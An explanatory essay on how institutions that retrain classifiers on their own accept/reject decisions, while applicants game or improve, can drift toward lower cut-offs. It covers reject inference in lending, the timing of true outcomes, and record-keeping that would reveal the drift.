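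AI writing tools probably shift the balance toward gaming, because they make it easier to change how an application reads without changing the applicant. In Xie and Zhang's formula, cutting the cost of a change to a quarter doubles a person's reach. With their standard settings, reach would rise from 0.45 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough for almost anyone to meet almost any cut-off.

### Where institutions get their labels

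*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on predictions that influence what they predict. It describes several kinds of feedback loop, which can occur together. Xie and Zhang's loop combines two of them: people react to the model, and the model's decisions determine its later training data.

However, decisions can determine the training data without becoming labels. Fybish and Susnjak describe a lender whose data includes only the loans it approved. Unlike Xie and Zhang's college, this lender learns which of those loans were repaid.

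An institution that trains on its past decisions is using hard labels, because each file records only an acceptance or a rejection. The Credit Approval data in Xie and Zhang's simulations has labels of this kind. To use sampled labels, an institution would have to keep the scores behind its decisions and draw labels from them.

Lenders come closer to self-labeling when they use reject inference, which means assigning outcomes to rejected applicants and adding them to the training data. An analyst first fits a model to the borrowers whose repayment is known and uses it to score the rejected applicants. There are several standard ways to turn these scores into labels:

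- With a hard cut-off, everyone below a chosen score counts as a defaulter and everyone else as having repaid. These are hard labels.
- In parcelling, the analyst sorts applicants into score bands and assigns defaults at random, at the rate expected in each band. These are close to sampled labels, although analysts often raise the default rates to be cautious.
- In fuzzy augmentation, each applicant enters the data twice, once as a defaulter and once as a repayer, weighted by the estimated probabilities. This gives the average of many sampled labels without the random noise.

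Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method for long-term fairness that also draws the missing labels at random from a model's predictions. They tested it in partly simulated settings, so it isn't evidence of what lenders do.

Even with hard labels, reject inference is unlikely to produce the drift that Xie and Zhang describe. The lender uses the model's labels for people it rejected and true outcomes for people it accepted. This removes the false positive labels that lower the college's cut-off. The remaining errors are mostly false negatives, which raise the cut-off.

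Suppose a lender faces the evenly spread population from the earlier examples, and nobody adapts. The lender fits a straight line to only the latest applicants, accepts anyone who scores at least one half, and marks everyone it rejects as a defaulter. Its cut-off starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.68 over the next three rounds. If the lender instead drew labels for rejected applicants from correct scores, the cut-off would stay at 0.50.

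An organization can also have a language model label résumés or social media posts, and train a smaller classifier on those labels. If the language model gives one answer per case, these are hard labels too. But the language model is the annotator, and its standard does not move when the classifier's does. If the classifier's cut-off fell well below that standard, the language model would label the people who gathered near the cut-off as negative, which would push the cut-off back up. The drift could continue only if the language model also learned from the classifier's decisions.

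Virginia Tech's AI essay reader does not meet the conditions either, as long as a person still scores every essay and the university can train on those scores. The institutions most at risk are those that stop collecting human judgments once the model seems to work and never look up what happened to the people it accepted.

### How soon the truth arrives

True outcomes can stop the drift only if they arrive in time. Small phone loans fall due within weeks, so a lender that retrains every few months can learn from its mistakes. A college that retrains every year waits much longer. Students it admits at t = 1 graduate around t = 5, but in the straight-line example it accepts everyone by t = 3. Björkegren and colleagues mention that a social media platform may take years to learn that people have gamed its ranking of posts.

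The outcomes may also depend on the decision, as when a bank's high interest rate causes the default that its model predicted. Fybish and Susnjak also describe hospitals that use a model to predict which patients will be readmitted and then give those patients extra care that keeps them out of the hospital. In both cases, the institution must know how it treated each person to tell whether the prediction was right.

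### Records that would reveal the drift

None of these studies follows an institution that retrains on its own decisions while applicants adapt to it. Goergen and colleagues did not retrain a model, and Björkegren and colleagues did not train their rules on decisions those rules had made. Björkegren's group knew of no earlier work that had tested this kind of manipulation-resistant rule on real people, so even how people respond to such rules has had little field testing.

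An institution could look for the loop in its own records, but it would learn little from its acceptance rate alone. In the straight-line example, the acceptance rate stays the same from t = 1 to t = 2 while the cut-off falls. The college would learn more by keeping a file of applicants from before the first model and running every new model on it. The file never changes, so if more of those applicants pass, the model has become more lenient.

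| t | Cut-off | Current applicants accepted | Old file accepted | Qualified share of the crowd, if people improve | If people only game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 95% | 59% | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 100% | 63% | 41% | 21% |

The last two columns describe the people who moved up to the previous round's cut-off and stopped there. An institution could find them by plotting how many applicants have each score and looking for a spike with a gap just below it. The spike shows that people are adapting, and their later outcomes show whether they improved.

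Outcomes near the cut-off are also fairly sensitive to drift. A college would need about 480 outcomes from each of the two rounds to detect a fall in the crowd's success rate from 50% to 41% (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). In the example, more than 800 people gather at the cut-off each round, so the college would have enough.

The fall in the overall qualification rate q, from 0.60 to 0.57 in the same example, is much harder to detect. The college can measure q only by assessing a random sample of all its applicants, including those it rejects. The assessors should not see the model's score, which could influence them. Detecting the 3-point drop would take about 4,200 assessments in each of the two rounds. Xie and Zhang's main simulations use 100 human labels per round. Even if the college used all of those labels on its current applicants, its estimate of q would have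 a margin of error of about 10 points.

The institution needs to record whether each label in its training data came from a person, an outcome or a model, and which version of the model produced it. Without these records, it can't later remove the model labels or find out what share of the data they make up.

A model's fit to its training data is a poor guide to how well it will perform once people respond to it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who retrains on true labels after people respond. In every round they report, the average squared error was below 2 on the training data and above 1,000 once people had responded to the new rule. A college that trains on its own hard labels has even less reason to trust a good fit, because the fit is measured partly against labels its model produced earlier.
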